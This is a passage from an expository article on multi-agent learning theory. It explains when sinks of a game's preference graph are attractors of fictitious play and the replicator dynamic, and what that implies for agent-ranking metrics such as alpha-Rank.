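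To see how the test works, suppose that heads and tails both earn 1. A player who begins to match their left neighbour doesn't switch at once, because the old strategy built up a better record over the previous two profiles. The player switches only when that lead is gone, so the players stay at each profile for as long as they stayed at the previous two together. If the first two stays last one round each, the next last 2, 3, 5 and 8 rounds, and each lap of the cycle eventually takes about 18 times as long as the one before.

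The test represents each switch by a matrix and multiplies the matrices to find how the players' records change over a whole lap. The cycle is stable if one growth factor is above 1 and larger than the others, and the records that grow at this rate make the players repeat the cycle. The paper proves that a cycle is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

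Because play stays at each profile for longer and longer, each player's average payoff never converges. With equal stakes, it keeps moving between 0.5 and 0.81, whereas equal time at each profile would give 0.67. In a cycle of four profiles, such as the inspection game's, the stays don't get longer as the cycle repeats, and the averages approach the mixed equilibrium.

### Sinks that fail to hold learners

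Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture. One of their counterexamples contains a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and 0 otherwise. From 000, any player gains by switching to 1, after which no one gains by switching, so no sequence of profitable switches leads from 000 to 111.

Gradual learners can still get from one to the other. If all three choose 1 with the same probability *w*, the replicator dynamic changes *w* at the rate

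*w*(1 − *w*)(1 − 2*w*)².

This is positive except when *w* is 0, 1/2 or 1. Players who start near 000 therefore move towards *w* = 1/2, where a tiny push can send them on to 111. In the full game, where two of the players have a third strategy, 000 and 111 belong to different sinks. Any attractor that contains 000 must also contain 111, so the game has two sinks but only one attractor.

Biggar and Papadimitriou call 000 a local source. It belongs to a sink, but in a smaller part of the game that lies partly outside the sink, every player gains by moving away from 000. They proved that the span of a sink with a local source is never an attractor. They also found a two-player game with two sinks but only one attractor.

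The route from 000 to 111 requires a coincidence, though. If one player starts with a slightly higher probability of choosing 1 than the other two, that player ends up choosing 1 and the others 0. The example disproves the conjecture, but it doesn't show that learners often leave a sink this way.

*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives a counterexample that needs no such coincidence. It has three players with two strategies each, and seven of the eight profiles form the only sink. When the first two players mix their strategies about evenly, the third player gains on average by switching. The switch would hurt in one of the four combinations of the first two players' strategies, where it leads to the excluded profile, but larger gains elsewhere outweigh the losses. Play that starts near the sink can therefore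 drift away from it under every "follow the regularized leader" rule considered in the paper.

Abbadi and colleagues also compared four games that differ in only one payoff and have identical preference graphs. Learners end up in different parts of the four games. The graph records which switches are profitable but not by how much, and gradual learners respond to both.

### When a sink does predict the outcome

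Some sinks are sure to be attractors. The table gives the known conditions for games without ties.

| Sink | Condition for its span to be an attractor of the replicator dynamic |
|---|---|
| One profile | None |
| Every combination of some of each player's strategies | None |
| A single cycle | None |
| Any sink of a two-player zero-sum game | None |
| Any other sink of a two-player game | The three-corner test is sufficient |
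| Any other sink | The total-gain test is sufficient |

The three-corner test, which Biggar and Papadimitriou call pseudoconvexity, applies to every choice of two strategies per player for which exactly three of the four resulting profiles are in the sink. Each player's gain is the change in their payoff if they alone switch to their other strategy, starting from the profile diagonally opposite the excluded one. The sink passes if the two gains never add up to more than zero.

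Abbadi and colleagues' total-gain test works for any number of players. For each pair of profiles, one inside the sink and one outside it, the test adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from their strategy in the inside profile to their strategy in the outside one. The sink passes if this sum is never above zero.

Three-player matching pennies passes the total-gain test if heads and tails earn the same, but fails if heads earns 1 and tails earns 9. For example, when players 1, 2 and 3 show heads, heads and tails, and the comparison profile is all tails, player 1 would lose 1 by switching to tails and player 2 would gain 9, for a total gain of 8. The cycle is still an attractor, because every sink that is a single cycle is an attractor. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that learners will leave the sink.

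A game's pure equilibria are its only attractors if the game has no ties and players can reach a pure equilibrium from every profile through profitable switches. Most games with many players, few strategies per player and at least one pure equilibrium meet both conditions.

### What this means for sink scores

Sinks help predict whether learning will settle. Karelas and colleagues describe simulations in which Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer tried several learning rules, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play, on random two-player games. The cycles of best responses in a game predicted whether the rules converged.

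Predicting how well the players will do is harder. In the three-resource example, Yan and colleagues' cycle-based metric is 4.875, close to the replicator learners' average performance of 4.93. In three-player matching pennies with equal stakes, if the evaluator cares only about one player, the metric is 0.67, but under fictitious play that player's average payoff keeps falling to 0.5. Yan and colleagues intended the metric as a lower bound on performance, but it isn't one for learners like these.

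The metric also uses sinks of the best-response graph, while the theorems about attractors use the preference graph. The difference matters for the program described earlier that wins 55 percent of its games against every rival. The metric ranks it no higher than the cycle of three Go programs, but replicator learners who give every program some probability at the start always end up using it, because it is the only program that doesn't lose on average to any other.

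The metric is still right for Yan and colleagues' own training method, because agents trained that way would stay in the cycle unless exploration took them out.

α-Rank uses the preference graph at large α, but it can give a positive score to a policy that learners abandon. Earlier, it gave 10 percent to a fourth Go program that beat only the value-network version of AlphaGo. Suppose this program loses every game to the policy-network version, as Zen does. Zen then does at least as well as the fourth program against every opponent, and better against all but one. Under the replicator dynamic, the fourth program's probability falls to zero.

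Abbadi and colleagues point out that two sets of rewards can rank every outcome the same way and still lead learners to very different results. Someone choosing rewards for training therefore can't rely on the ranking alone.
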